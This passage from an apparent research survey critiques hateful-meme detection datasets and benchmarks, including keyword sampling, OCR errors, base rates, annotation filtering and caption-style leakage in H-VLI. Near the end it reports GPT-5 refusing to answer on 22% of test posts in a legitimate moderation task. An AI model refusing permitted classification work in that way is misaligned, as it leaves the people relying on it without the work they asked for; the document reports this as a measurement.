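On the website Pinterest, users save images in themed collections and describe them with tags. In spring 2021, Kirk and colleagues searched it for memes and labelled each one according to the search term that found it. They labelled memes hateful if they came up for "sexist", "offensive", "vulgar" or one of three demeaning terms for women, and benign if they came up for words such as "funny", "wholesome", "food" and "student". Without duplicates, the collection had 2,840 memes, 37% of them labelled hateful.

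Many of the Pinterest memes looked unlike anything in Hateful Memes. A classifier that sorted memes by type labeled 77.3% of the Pinterest memes as traditional (a picture with words on it), 15.3% as text on a plain background, and 7.4% as screenshots. It labeled 95.6% of Hateful Memes as traditional. All the memes in that dataset are traditional, so the other 4.4% are errors, and the Pinterest figures may be off by a similar amount.

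The Pinterest memes also give classifiers more shortcuts. Software found faces in 52% of the hateful ones and 39% of the benign ones. In Hateful Memes the shares are 73% and 72%, as expected when many benign memes reuse a hateful meme's picture. A simple word-counting classifier reached 68.2% accuracy on the Pinterest memes and 60.7% on Hateful Memes, where guessing gives 50%. Some of the search terms are among the most common phrases in the hateful Pinterest captions, which helps that classifier.

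### Reading the caption off the image

Hateful Memes supplies each caption as text, but optical character recognition (OCR) software has to read a found meme's caption off the image. Kirk and colleagues tested three OCR programs on 100 memes from Hateful Memes and 100 from Pinterest, with image clean-up tuned to one set or the other. They scored the output against hand-typed captions from 0 (no words in common) to 1. The best combination of program and clean-up for Pinterest scored 0.67 there but only 0.32 on Hateful Memes. Captions in Hateful Memes always have the same white, black-edged typeface, while many Pinterest memes have their text outside the picture, and settings that work well for one style work poorly for the other.

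The team then took models already trained on Hateful Memes and tested them on three samples: 540 memes from Hateful Memes with the supplied captions, the same memes with machine-read captions, and 540 Pinterest memes with machine-read captions. The scores are F1 for the hateful class. MMBT-Grid feeds image features into BERT together with the caption.

| Model | Hateful Memes, supplied captions | Hateful Memes, machine-read captions | Pinterest, machine-read captions |
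|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, classifier trained on Hateful Memes | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |
| CLIP, no training on memes | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.543 |
| Late Fusion | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Image-Grid | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| MMBT-Grid | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Text BERT | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Concat BERT | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |

Late Fusion lost 12 points in all, about 3 from machine-read captions and 9 from the switch to Pinterest memes. Text BERT lost 9 points from machine-read captions and did not drop further on Pinterest. Kirk and colleagues write that all three models combining images and text did worse on Pinterest than on Hateful Memes with machine-read captions, but MMBT-Grid did slightly better on Pinterest.

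CLIP's performance stayed steady. It received no caption as text and probably read the printed words from the image, so it did not depend on a separate OCR program that could fail.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look. A program that flags every meme has a precision of 37% and misses nothing, which gives an F1 of 0.54. Only the trained version of CLIP beats that on Hateful Memes, and only the two CLIP versions beat it on Pinterest, one of them barely. F1 also depends on the threshold, so a model that rarely flags anything scores low even if it ranks the memes well. AUROC would have shown whether the models had become worse at ranking the memes or only needed a different threshold.

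The samples also differ in difficulty. The 540 Pinterest memes match the unseen development set in size and hateful share, but that set contains only multimodal hate and confounders. The Pinterest memes were not filtered to remove unimodal hate, and no confounders were added.

The labels are the study's main weakness, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. They checked 50 memes from each group by hand and found that 40 of the "hateful" ones were hateful and 47 of the "benign" ones were benign. At those rates, a detector that classified every meme correctly would reach an F1 of about 0.84 against the keyword labels. Pinterest also blocks searches for racist memes and racial slurs, so the hateful group leans heavily towards sexism, whereas race and religion dominate Hateful Memes. This difference may explain some of Late Fusion's drop. The team planned to have several people label the collection,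 which would have fixed the labelling errors but not the skew towards sexism.

*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general language model from Google, to copy out each meme's caption and describe its picture, then passed both texts to a small classifier. The loss from misread captions is probably smaller with such a model than with the OCR programs of 2021.

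Captions printed on memes still complicate experiments. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) covers locally made memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. Its experiments include machine translations of the captions, but the original words stay on the image, so a model that can read them receives the caption in two languages.

### Three datasets of posts as people made them

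Researchers have built much larger collections of real posts than the Pinterest one, and each has paid for its realism in a different way.

MMHS150K is the largest of these datasets. Gomez, Gibert and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection in Multimodal Publications*, gathered tweets in real time from September 2018 to February 2019, before Twitter's moderators had acted on users' reports. They kept tweets with an image and at least one of 51 terms common in hateful tweets, then discarded the 23% whose image was mostly text, such as screenshots of other tweets. Text-only images and screenshots make up nearly the same share on Pinterest, so even this collection leaves out a common kind of real post.

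Each tweet was labelled by majority vote among three crowd workers. This was cheap enough to cover 149,823 tweets, but the labels are poor. Gomez and colleagues noticed that several workers simply looked for slurs, and they discarded answers given in under three seconds. *Deciphering Implicit Hate* reports that agreement between the workers was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.15. Annotators with at least four weeks of training reached only 0.40 on a sample of 5,000 of the tweets, so the low agreement is partly because the tweets themselves are hard to label.

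Gomez and colleagues found that adding images barely improved detection. Their text-only model had an AUROC of 0.732, and the best of three models that also received the image had 0.734. An image-only model had 0.589. They attribute the small gain to noisy labels and to the small number of tweets whose hate depends on both text and image. H-VLI, a later benchmark of implicit hate, reuses their dataset.

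HarMeme is smaller and more carefully labelled. For *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) searched Google Images and public Instagram groups for memes about COVID-19 and the American election held during the pandemic, and kept 3,544. They rejected memes that were unreadable, not in English, or made only of text or only of a picture. They also rejected cartoons because they are hard for AI systems to analyse, so the test is easier than classifying memes as they appear online.

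Their annotators spent about eight and a half minutes on each meme. Agreement between them (kappa) was 0.30 in a trial on 200 memes and 0.70 afterwards. *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) added a second collection, of 3,552 memes on American politics.

HarMeme labels memes as "harmful", a broader category than "hateful" that includes memes that damage a politician's reputation or a news company. Only 327 of the 1,249 harmful COVID memes and 125 of the 1,706 harmful politics memes target a community. Most of the others attack individuals, organisations or society at large, and would usually be benign under the definition used for Hateful Memes.

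MAMI covers only misogyny. Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 5*, found memes through discussions about women, forums whose members call themselves anti-feminist, recent events involving famous women, and hashtags such as #girl and #feminist. They labelled about 15,000 memes through crowdsourcing and released 11,000, half of them misogynous. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.58 on whether a meme is misogynous and 0.34 on the kind of misogyny.

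| Dataset | Items | Positive label | Share with that label | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHS150K | 149,823 tweets | Hateful | 25% | 0.15 |
| HarMeme | 3,544 memes | Harmful | 35% | 0.70 |
| MAMI | 11,000 memes | Misogynous | 50% | 0.58 |

The MAMI competition did not use confounders, and the teams' models evidently learned the subject matter of misogynous memes better than their meaning. At least three quarters of the 65 teams wrongly flagged each of 109 harmless memes in the test set, out of 500, but as many teams missed only 12 of the 500 misogynous ones. Of the 109, 38% contained words typical of misogynous memes, such as "kitchen" or "dishwasher", and 31% were close-up pictures of women. Some were feminist memes that answered a sexist joke.

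### What a keyword search misses

The skunk meme's caption, "love the way you smell today", contains no word that would appear on a list of hateful terms, so the search that produced MMHS150K would not return it. The same is true of the tumbleweed meme. Searching for hateful words therefore excludes most multimodal hate before annotation begins.

This affects much of the field. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, lists dozens collected by keyword, including MMHS150K.

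A list of terms also affects which groups appear as targets. Only 163 tweets in MMHS150K are labeled as attacks on religion, whereas 39% of the hateful memes in the Hateful Memes development set attack religion. Differences between the platforms may explain some of this gap, but a list with few terms for religious groups would produce the same result.

Searching tags, as Kirk and colleagues did, is somewhat better. They preferred it to running a text classifier over the captions because users probably consider the whole meme when they tag it. The search can therefore find a sexist joke with an innocent caption if somebody tagged it "sexist". But people who share hate approvingly may well tag it "funny", which would put it in the benign group.

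The benign memes need a source as well. If one list of search terms supplies both classes, as in MMHS150K, a model has to tell hateful from harmless uses of the same words, though every example still contains one of them. Separate lists make the classes easier to tell apart. *SAFE-MEME* (2024) describes a collection made by searching for particular kinds of bigotry on one side and "funny memes" or "viral memes" on the other, which a model could separate largely by topic. The same project added a separate set of 1,238 memes built around confounders, which are a harder test.

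Searching for harmless words that people use as code can recover some covert hate. *Deciphering Implicit Hate* included several such words, among them "wall", "card" and "caravan", in the search terms for half of its sample, and 63% of the tweets that its annotators marked hateful were implicit. That share is probably too high for Twitter as a whole, because of how the team chose the terms. The team also searched within MMHS150K, so every tweet it found had already matched that dataset's original list of hateful terms.

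### Whether text or image carries over

If models learn the same skill from found and rebuilt memes, a model trained on one set should work on another. In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) trained three classifiers on each of Hateful Memes, HarMeme and MAMI and tested them on all three datasets. The table gives macro-F1 for UNITER, the classifier that transferred best. The last row is for a BERT model trained on about 107,000 text posts from nine other hate speech datasets and tested on the memes' captions alone.

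| Trained on | Tested on HarMeme | Tested on MAMI | Tested on Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| MAMI | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Hateful Memes | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Text-only datasets (BERT) | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Nearly all the transfer scores are close to 0.5, about what a coin toss would score on each of these tests, so they show that neither the text nor the image carried over well. The clearest exceptions are UNITER going from Hateful Memes to HarMeme (0.57) and VisualBERT going from Hateful Memes to MAMI (0.60), and both models use the image. Aggarwal and colleagues instead conclude that classifiers transfer mainly through the text, since the text-only model does about as well as the others on unfamiliar memes.

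They offer two further pieces of evidence, each from a single classifier that processes text and image separately and joins the features at the end. One uses Shapley values, which measure how much a model's output changes, on average, when a word or an image patch is present instead of hidden. Text accounted for 83% of the total. This figure measures text's influence on the verdicts, whether or not they were right.

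The team also made a new set of confounders from 100 hateful memes showing well-known people. For image confounders, they replaced the person by hand with a counterpart, such as Anne Frank in place of Adolf Hitler. For text confounders, they edited the caption with a program called Polyjuice. The classifier trained on Hateful Memes scored 0.75 on the text confounders and 0.43 on the image confounders. Averaged over all versions of the classifier, the gap was 0.18.

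Lippe and colleagues' models had the same weakness, but the size of the gap is less certain. The team searched all of Hateful Memes for its originals, so the classifier had probably trained on many of them and may have memorised their captions as hateful. Replacing a famous person also doesn't reliably remove hate, and a cruel caption over a picture of Anne Frank may be worse than the original. Twelve volunteers rated the memes, though, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.8.

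The paper mistakenly describes the benign confounders in Hateful Memes as labelled hateful. The 37.56% hateful share it reports for the dataset is only possible if they are labelled benign.

Larger models have not solved the transfer problem by themselves. In *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on Hateful Memes. The model's accuracy on HarMeme was then 48.5%, compared with 79.1% after training on HarMeme itself. Labelling every HarMeme test item harmless would give 65% accuracy.

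Their own method classifies a new meme by a vote among the most similar labelled memes. A version of LLaVA trained on Hateful Memes reached 81.9% on HarMeme when the vote used labelled HarMeme examples. Much of that gain probably comes from access to HarMeme's labels, which reflect a broader definition of harm than the model could have learned from Hateful Memes.

*SyRHM* (2026) reports a consistent result for a system that looks up similar memes before judging HarMeme items. Its accuracy was 75.1% with examples from MultiOFF, which has many political memes, 70.3% with HarMeme's own examples, and 68.9% with examples from Hateful Memes, where politics is rare. Shared subject matter seems to matter more than whether the memes were made in the same way.

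*Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tests transfer in the opposite direction, from found memes to rebuilt ones. Its classifier was trained on PrideMM, a set of memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement, and beat the strongest competitor on Hateful Memes by 3.1 points of accuracy. On HarMeme, trained classifiers still did better than general language models.

### How rare hate changes the result

All these datasets contain a far higher share of hate than a platform does. In *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day, and on average 0.7% were hateful. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same day, found 0.29%. The figures probably differ partly because the earlier study counted attacks on political groups, its most common target, while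 the later one followed Twitter's own policy. Both figures are for tweets rather than memes, but they are far below the 37% in the Pinterest sample.

This rarity lowers a detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

precision = (hateful share × catch rate) / (hateful share × catch rate + benign share × false-alarm rate)

A classifier that catches 85% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 15% of benign ones would be about as accurate as trained people are on Hateful Memes. The table shows its results on 100,000 posts as hate becomes rarer.

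| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful posts flagged | Benign posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (MAMI) | 42,500 | 7,500 | 85% |
| 25% (MMHS150K) | 21,250 | 11,250 | 65% |
| 1% | 850 | 14,850 | 5% |
| 0.29% | 247 | 14,957 | 2% |

To keep a precision of 85% when 1% of posts are hateful, the classifier would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 15% to 0.15%. The seen test set of Hateful Memes has only 510 benign memes, too few to confirm such a rate. A model that classified all of them correctly could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, only 59% of its flags would be right if 1% of posts were hateful.

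The calculation assumes that error rates stay the same, but they would change. Most benign memes in the seen test set are confounders, which resemble hateful memes by design, so a model should make fewer false alarms on holiday snapshots. But platforms also have many posts that insult people without attacking a protected group. In the 2026 study, such tweets made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores.

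In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. The score fell from 87.2% on purpose-built tests of known difficulties to 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on a random sample of real tweets. Some of that fall is expected, because a detector that ranks posts at random has an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts, which was under 1% in the random sample. The 2026 study found no threshold at which any tested detector had both high precision and high recall (the share of hateful tweets it catches), and GPT-5.1 showed a similar trade-off.

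The ranking was still useful, because about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. If 0.29% of 100,000 tweets were hateful, moderators who read the top 3,200 would find about 145 hateful ones, or one in 22, compared with one in 345 if they read tweets at random.

This rarity is also why researchers rely on keywords. Finding 1,000 hateful tweets by random sampling would require labelling about 345,000 tweets, and far more if the hate had to depend on an image. Measuring a model's precision requires far fewer labels, because annotators label only the posts it flags. A benchmark of constructed memes could therefore include a large random sample of ordinary posts, with precision on that sample reported next to the score on the confounders.

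## Adding rare implicit cases by filtering and generated captions

Keyword searches miss most of the hate that depends on both a picture and its words. Facebook AI addressed this by rebuilding and editing existing memes. A model can also write the missing cases, as Sun and colleagues had one do for H-VLI (Hate via Vision-Language Interplay), a benchmark of 5,569 posts. Most of these posts are laid out like tweets, with a picture and separate text.

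### Three labels and eight patterns

Every post in H-VLI has three yes/no labels: whether the text is hateful by itself, whether the picture is, and whether the two are hateful together. The labels form a three-digit code, with 1 for hateful and 0 for not hateful, so the skunk meme would be 001 and the roses meme 000.

Sun and colleagues group the eight possible codes into three levels of difficulty. The examples below are invented, and being mean counts as hateful. The counts cover 1,172 of the 1,178 test posts because a model's interface rejected the other six. Based on the published scores, those six seem to have been one easy, one normal and four hard posts.

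| Code (text, picture, both) | Level | Test posts | Harmless stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Easy | 361 | Roses, "love the way you smell today" |
| 011 | Easy | 40 | A locker with "you stink" painted on it, "so true" |
| 101 | Easy | 126 | Roses, "you stink" |
| 111 | Easy | 192 | The painted locker, "you really do stink" |
| 100 | Normal | 119 | A pig in mud, "what a filthy pig" |
| 010 | Normal | 169 | The painted locker, "whoever did this should apologise" |
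| 001 | Hard | 99 | Skunk, "love the way you smell today" |
| 110 | Hard | 66 | The painted locker, "You stink. Every morning for a year." |

An easy post is hateful exactly when at least one of its parts is. A normal post has one hateful part, but the other part makes the post harmless. A hard post has either harmless parts that are hateful together (001) or two hateful parts that are harmless together (110), as when a victim shows what someone wrote about them.

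H-VLI's scheme improves on Hateful Memes by labelling the picture and the text directly. Facebook AI's annotators worked out where the hate was by trying to replace one or the other, so they could put a meme in the wrong group if they couldn't find a suitable stock photograph. H-VLI also covers posts that quote or condemn hate, which a moderation system could easily remove by mistake.

Sun and colleagues describe the benchmark as having a "remarkably high density" of challenging implicit hate, but the counts do little to support this. Hard posts make up 14% of the test set, and implicit hate (001) makes up 8%. By comparison, multimodal hate makes up 38% of the seen test set of Hateful Memes. With only 99 implicit posts, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 4.4 points, so a five-point gap between two models on these posts is weak evidence that one is better.

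### Real posts and generated captions

The real posts come from MMHS150K, whose crowd workers agreed barely more often than chance. Sun and colleagues kept only tweets that all three workers had labelled the same way, leaving 5,232 candidates. This removes a lot of noise but also favours obvious cases, because several of the workers had just looked for slurs, which are the easiest thing for hurried workers to agree on.

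The team generated 7,506 candidates for the scarce patterns with Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen3-VL-Plus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pictures were real and came from MMHS150K, Hateful Memes and a Google Images search for pictures that relate to a protected group but are neutral in themselves.

The models wrote captions that make a post with a hateful part harmless by opposing that part, giving it an innocent context, quoting it to criticise it, or describing it from the victim's side. To create implicit hate, the team collected texts that rely on stereotypes or metaphors, had Gemini reword them, and paired each with a random picture linked to the group concerned.

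Random pairing limits what the implicit cases can test. The picture only has to show which group the text is about, so any other picture of that group would work equally well. In the skunk example, this would be like putting the caption about smell over any smelly animal. Many real memes depend on a more specific detail, such as a facial expression or an object in the background.

The method also lacks the check that confounders provide. Sun and colleagues do not report placing the reworded sentences over unrelated pictures, in the way that the skunk caption also appears over a picture of roses. A model that learns to flag such sentences whatever the picture shows would therefore score no worse on these posts.

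The 5,232 real and 7,506 generated candidates total 12,738, but the filtering starts with 8,802, and Sun and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other 3,936. Perhaps they had only some of the candidates annotated. If the 8,802 came from these two pools, anywhere from 41% to 85% of them could be generated.

The share of generated captions matters because a post's source is linked to its difficulty. Real tweets are mostly easy, with some of normal difficulty, while most normal and hard posts use generated captions. A model may do worse on hard posts because of the interplay of picture and words, or because it is less used to generated captions over loosely matched pictures. Reporting scores separately for real and generated posts would help distinguish these explanations.

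### Labels from people and labels from models

Ten graduate students with backgrounds in psychology or sociology annotated the posts, with three annotating each post. They saw the text and picture along with hints from two models. Qwen-Plus labelled the text and explained its label, and Qwen3-VL-Plus did the same for the picture. The annotators labelled only the combination, choosing from six options: not hateful, racist, sexist, homophobic, religious hate or other hate.

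Two of the three digits in each code therefore come from a model, and Sun and colleagues report no human check of them, which makes the difficulty levels less reliable. If Qwen-Plus misses a hateful allusion in a caption, it labels the text harmless. When the annotators then recognise the allusion and call the post hateful, the post counts as implicit multimodal hate, even though the text was hateful by itself. Conversely, a model may label a caption hateful because it quotes an insult, even if the caption condemns that insult.

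Some of the supposedly implicit posts are also not well hidden. In a detection method described below, Qwen3-VL-Plus screened the test posts for explicit signs of hate and reported them in 60 of the 99 posts coded 001. The model received text and picture together, so this does not prove that the separate labels for each are wrong, but it is odd for a class defined by the absence of overt hate.

H-VLI relies on one model to assess each part. A later dataset, *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026), has a stricter procedure. It covers sequences of generated images that are harmless individually but harmful together. Three models from different companies checked each item, which received an automatic label only if all three results matched. The results often differed, so two annotators with doctoral-level training also reviewed every sequence.

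Model hints can also influence the people who see them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The workers' majority votes matched 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels when they saw no suggestions and 81% to 87% when they did. When the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38%. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but they made GPT-4 appear more accurate. Its average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers scored it against labels made with its help.

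Sun and colleagues tested for this risk by having the same annotators label 500 new posts without hints. Before filtering, kappa was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. After filtering, it was 0.94 in both cases. They conclude that the hints had a negligible effect.

The figures before filtering are mildly reassuring that the hints did not pull everyone towards the same answers. If they had, agreement should have been clearly higher with hints, as it was in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. The difference was 0.02, which could be due to chance on 500 posts. The annotators were also better trained than crowd workers, and the hints concerned the parts rather than the label they had to choose.

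But the test compares agreement on different posts, so it cannot show whether hints changed the labels. That would require two groups to label the same posts, one with hints and one without. The test also doesn't check the labels for text alone and picture alone, which the models supplied in either case. The matching 0.94 figures are not further evidence, since the filter produces that figure almost by itself.

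### What the filters removed

| Step | Posts removed | Posts left |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | | 8,802 |
| Quality check | 364 | 8,438 |
| Consensus check | 2,593 | 5,845 |
| Intent check | 276 | 5,569 |

The quality check removed blurred pictures and nonsensical text. When an annotator was unsure about a post, another expert decided, and the post stayed in the dataset.

According to the appendix, the consensus check discarded a post only when no two of the three annotators agreed. That requires one to answer "not hateful" and the other two to choose different kinds of hate. It is hard to believe that this happened for 2,593 posts, or 31% of those left after the quality check.

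The kappa figures suggest a different rule, that the check discarded nearly every post with a split vote. Suppose 36% of the posts were hateful, as in the final dataset. Two annotators answering at random in those proportions would disagree on 46% of posts. A kappa of 0.59 means that pairs of annotators disagreed 41% as often as that, or on about 19% of posts. In a two-to-one vote, two of the three pairs disagree, so about 28% of posts would have had a split vote. If kappa also counts disagreement over the kind of hate, the share could be as high as 35%. The check removed 31%, which is about what it would remove under that rule. By the same calculation, a kappa of 0.94 means that only 4% to 5% of the final posts had split votes.

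The rise from 0.59 to 0.94 therefore comes mostly from removing the posts that annotators disagreed about. Keeping only unanimous posts can make any labels look reliable. If three people labelled posts by tossing coins, they would all agree on a quarter of them, and those posts alone would have a kappa of 1. H-VLI's annotators were not tossing coins, but some of their unanimous votes must still be luck. New annotators would need to label a sample of the final posts to show how clear those posts are. Sun and colleagues compare the 0.94 with kappas of 0.15 to 0.78 for other datasets, which is unfair to any dataset whose figure describes the labels before filtering.

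Disagreement among annotators also varies by label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a set of text posts sorted into hateful, offensive and normal. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of its training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 68% of the posts labelled offensive, 51% of those labelled hateful and 36% of those labelled normal. A filter that drops disputed posts thus mainly removes those near the line between offensive and hateful, where moderators most need help.

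Removing posts that annotators disagree on makes a test easier. For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected five judgements of offensiveness on each of 10,753 tweets. Their best classifier had an F1 of 0.86 on tweets with a unanimous vote, 0.77 where the vote was four to one, and 0.57 where it was three to two. They found the same pattern in 81 entries to a competition on offensive language, where F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.66 as disagreement rose.

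The disputed labels contained some signal. Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier only on tweets with three-to-two votes, and its F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.51 when they replaced the labels with random ones. They recommend including more disputed items in test sets.

There is a reasonable case for the filter. H-VLI is meant to test whether a model can combine a picture with words, and a missed insult is better evidence of failure when three people recognised it than when the label is doubtful. Still, it would be better to publish the disputed posts as a separate set with their vote counts. Researchers could then use the clear posts to test understanding and the disputed ones to see what models do near the boundary.

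The intent check is harder to defend. It keeps a post only if the annotators' majority label matches the label the generator was told to produce or, for a real post, its source label. Suppose a model is asked to write a harmless caption for the skunk photograph and produces "someone has a new perfume". All three annotators call the post mean, so the check discards it. But the post is an excellent test item, because people recognise an insult in a caption that was supposed to be harmless.

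The check therefore removes the generators' mistakes. This could favour the two generators, which Sun and colleagues also tested. The effect on overall scores must be small, since the check removed only 276 posts, or 4.7% of those that reached it. Even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had been wrong on all of them, its overall accuracy would have been 78% instead of 82%. But some of the generators' mistakes probably divided the annotators, so the consensus check had already removed them. Since people had labelled the 276 posts anyway, the team could have kept them with the human labels.

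### Scores by difficulty

The table gives accuracy on the hateful-or-not task. The first four rows are rules that don't judge the combination of image and text, and their scores are calculated from the test counts. BERT was trained on H-VLI's 4,391 training posts and received only the text. The other models were released in 2024 and 2025 and have since been superseded. They had no training on H-VLI and answered a single prompt.

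| Rule or model | Easy | Normal | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 50% | 100% | 40% | 61% |
| Flags everything | 50% | 0% | 60% | 39% |
| Flags a post if either part is labelled hateful | 100% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Flags a post if its text is labelled hateful | 94% | 59% | 0% | 72% |
| BERT, text only | 73.3% | 85.5% | 39.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 93.6% | 50.7% | 24.8% | 74.3% |
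| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 61.2% | 78.1% | 81.9% |

All normal posts are harmless, so the score on them only measures how well a model avoids false alarms. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 61% of them and did worse on normal posts than on hard ones. This is consistent with a model that tends to flag a post whenever one part looks hateful.

The hard score combines two opposite skills, finding hidden hate and recognising harmless uses of hateful material. GPT-4o's 61.5% is about what a program would score by flagging every post as hateful. It missed only 26 of the 462 hateful posts in the whole test, so most of its 65 errors on hard posts must have been false alarms, including at least 39 of the 66 posts coded 110. GPT-4o was therefore good at finding implicit hate and poor at recognising harmless uses, which can't be seen from the single score. Sun and colleagues could have reported each of the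 eight patterns separately.

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest hard score of the single-prompt models. It may have had an advantage because it reworded the texts for the implicit posts, but Qwen3-VL-Plus, the other caption writer, scored only 31.5%.

GPT-5's score on hard posts depends heavily on the question. It scored 24.8% when Sun and colleagues asked only whether a post was hateful, but 69.2% when they asked for the kind of hate, a more demanding task. A correct answer about the kind of hate implies a correct answer about whether the post is hateful, so GPT-5 could evidently handle more of these posts than the lower score indicates.

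GPT-5 also refused to answer for 22% of the test posts. On the kind-of-hate task it refused 78 of the 169 hard posts, including 44 of the 66 coded 110. Sun and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, so the 69.2% is 63 correct answers on the 91 hard posts that GPT-5 answered. Counting refusals as errors lowers the score to 37%. They probably should count as errors for a moderation system, since someone still has to decide about the post.

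The same paper proposes a detection method called ARCADE, which imitates a trial. One model acts as prosecutor and looks for signs of hate, another defends the post by looking for innocent readings, and a third acts as judge. Posts with explicit signs of hate get one exchange, and the others get up to three. If the prosecutor finds nothing, the case ends there.

The method raised GPT-5's accuracy at judging whether posts were hateful from 74.3% to 88.1% and cut its refusals from 259 to 81. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 85.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only about one point. GPT-4o gained most on normal posts, where the defender's role is clear, and lost five points on easy posts. GPT-5 gained most on hard posts, where its accuracy rose from 25% to 69%. In a test with Qwen3-VL-Plus in every role, sending all posts through the long debate lowered accuracy at identifying the kind of hate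 from 80.0% to 74.5%.

Sun and colleagues call the initial screening reliable because it put over 90% of the posts with a hateful part on the short track. This evidence is partly circular, because Qwen3-VL-Plus did the screening and had also labelled the pictures.

### What the captions give away

BERT's 85.5% on normal posts is surprisingly high for a model that never received the pictures. In 119 of the 288 normal posts, the text alone is labelled hateful and the picture makes the post harmless, so a text-only model should wrongly flag them. BERT made about 42 errors on all 288 normal posts. Even if all of those errors were among the 119, it classified the other 77 (65%) correctly.

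A tendency to answer "not hateful" does not explain this, because BERT flagged 43% of the test posts as hateful and only 39% are. Its recall and F1 imply 192 false alarms. About 42 of them were on normal posts and at most 66 on posts coded 110. That leaves at least 84 on the 361 posts that are harmless in every respect, a false-alarm rate of 23% or more. The rate on normal posts was only 15%, although every normal post has a hateful part.

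A likely explanation is that the generated captions have a recognisable style. Many of the harmless posts are real tweets from MMHS150K, which collected only tweets containing terms common in hateful ones, so they resemble hateful posts to a text classifier. Many of the normal posts have captions that a model wrote following a plan. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a caption about an offensive picture reads, "Can we please move past this lazy attempt at social commentary?" A classifier could learn from the text alone that tidy complaints like this are harmless.

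This is an inference, since Sun and colleagues do not report BERT's scores on real and generated posts separately. Another possible explanation is that the text-only labels, which come from Qwen-Plus, are wrong, and BERT correctly treated the captions as harmless. The captions may also contain the evidence that makes the post harmless, as when a victim reports an insult. In either case, the picture is not what makes these posts harmless, so the normal group does not test what it is supposed to test.

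Research on other generated text makes the first explanation plausible. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had three language models recreate part of a dataset in which crowd workers read a sentence and wrote others that follow from it, contradict it or might be true. They then trained BERT to predict the relation from the added sentence alone. BERT was right 72% of the time on the crowd workers' sentences and 86% to 96% of the time on the models' sentences, compared with 33% for random guessing. The models often reused phrases. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly in contradictions, because few people in the original scenes were swimming.

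Proebsting and Poliak studied unfiltered output from older models, whereas H-VLI's posts passed three checks, none of which covers style. A caption can be generated to be harmless, and three annotators can agree that it is, even if it follows the same formula as many others.

The label seems harder to predict from the images than from the text. The images could have revealed the label, because many of them came from different sources for different patterns. *From Knowing to Abstaining* describes a benchmark of unanswerable questions in which a probe using only the images reached an AUROC of 83.99, because the questions had been paired with images from a different source. On H-VLI, ViT, a trained image-only model, flagged 41% of hateful posts and 39% of harmless ones, which is close to guessing. Adding ViT to BERT raised accuracy only from 71.5% to 72.7%, so this simple combination relied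 almost entirely on the text.

Designers can look for such a style before they release a dataset. The text-only check by Brown and colleagues scores each test item with a model trained only on other items, and a high score means that the text reveals the answer. It took 36 minutes for a test of 5,130 questions, so it would take minutes for H-VLI's 1,178 posts.

A text-only model's score would need careful interpretation, because the text in H-VLI is often legitimate evidence. A model that judged every caption correctly on its own would score 72% overall, but it would be wrong on every post coded 011, 100, 001 or 110. If a text-only model is often right on those posts, the wording of the captions is revealing the label.

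Deleting the offending items is one remedy, but it can remove much of a benchmark. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions from VSI-Bench with hand-written filters. A trained model's score then fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without visual input and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. Cutting H-VLI by the same share would leave fewer than 50 implicit posts in the test set.

It would be better to prevent the problem by giving every pattern the same mixture of real, human-written and generated captions, so that a caption's style does not predict its label. Another option is to pair each generated caption with two pictures, one that makes it hateful and one that makes it harmless.

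## Generating controlled pairs

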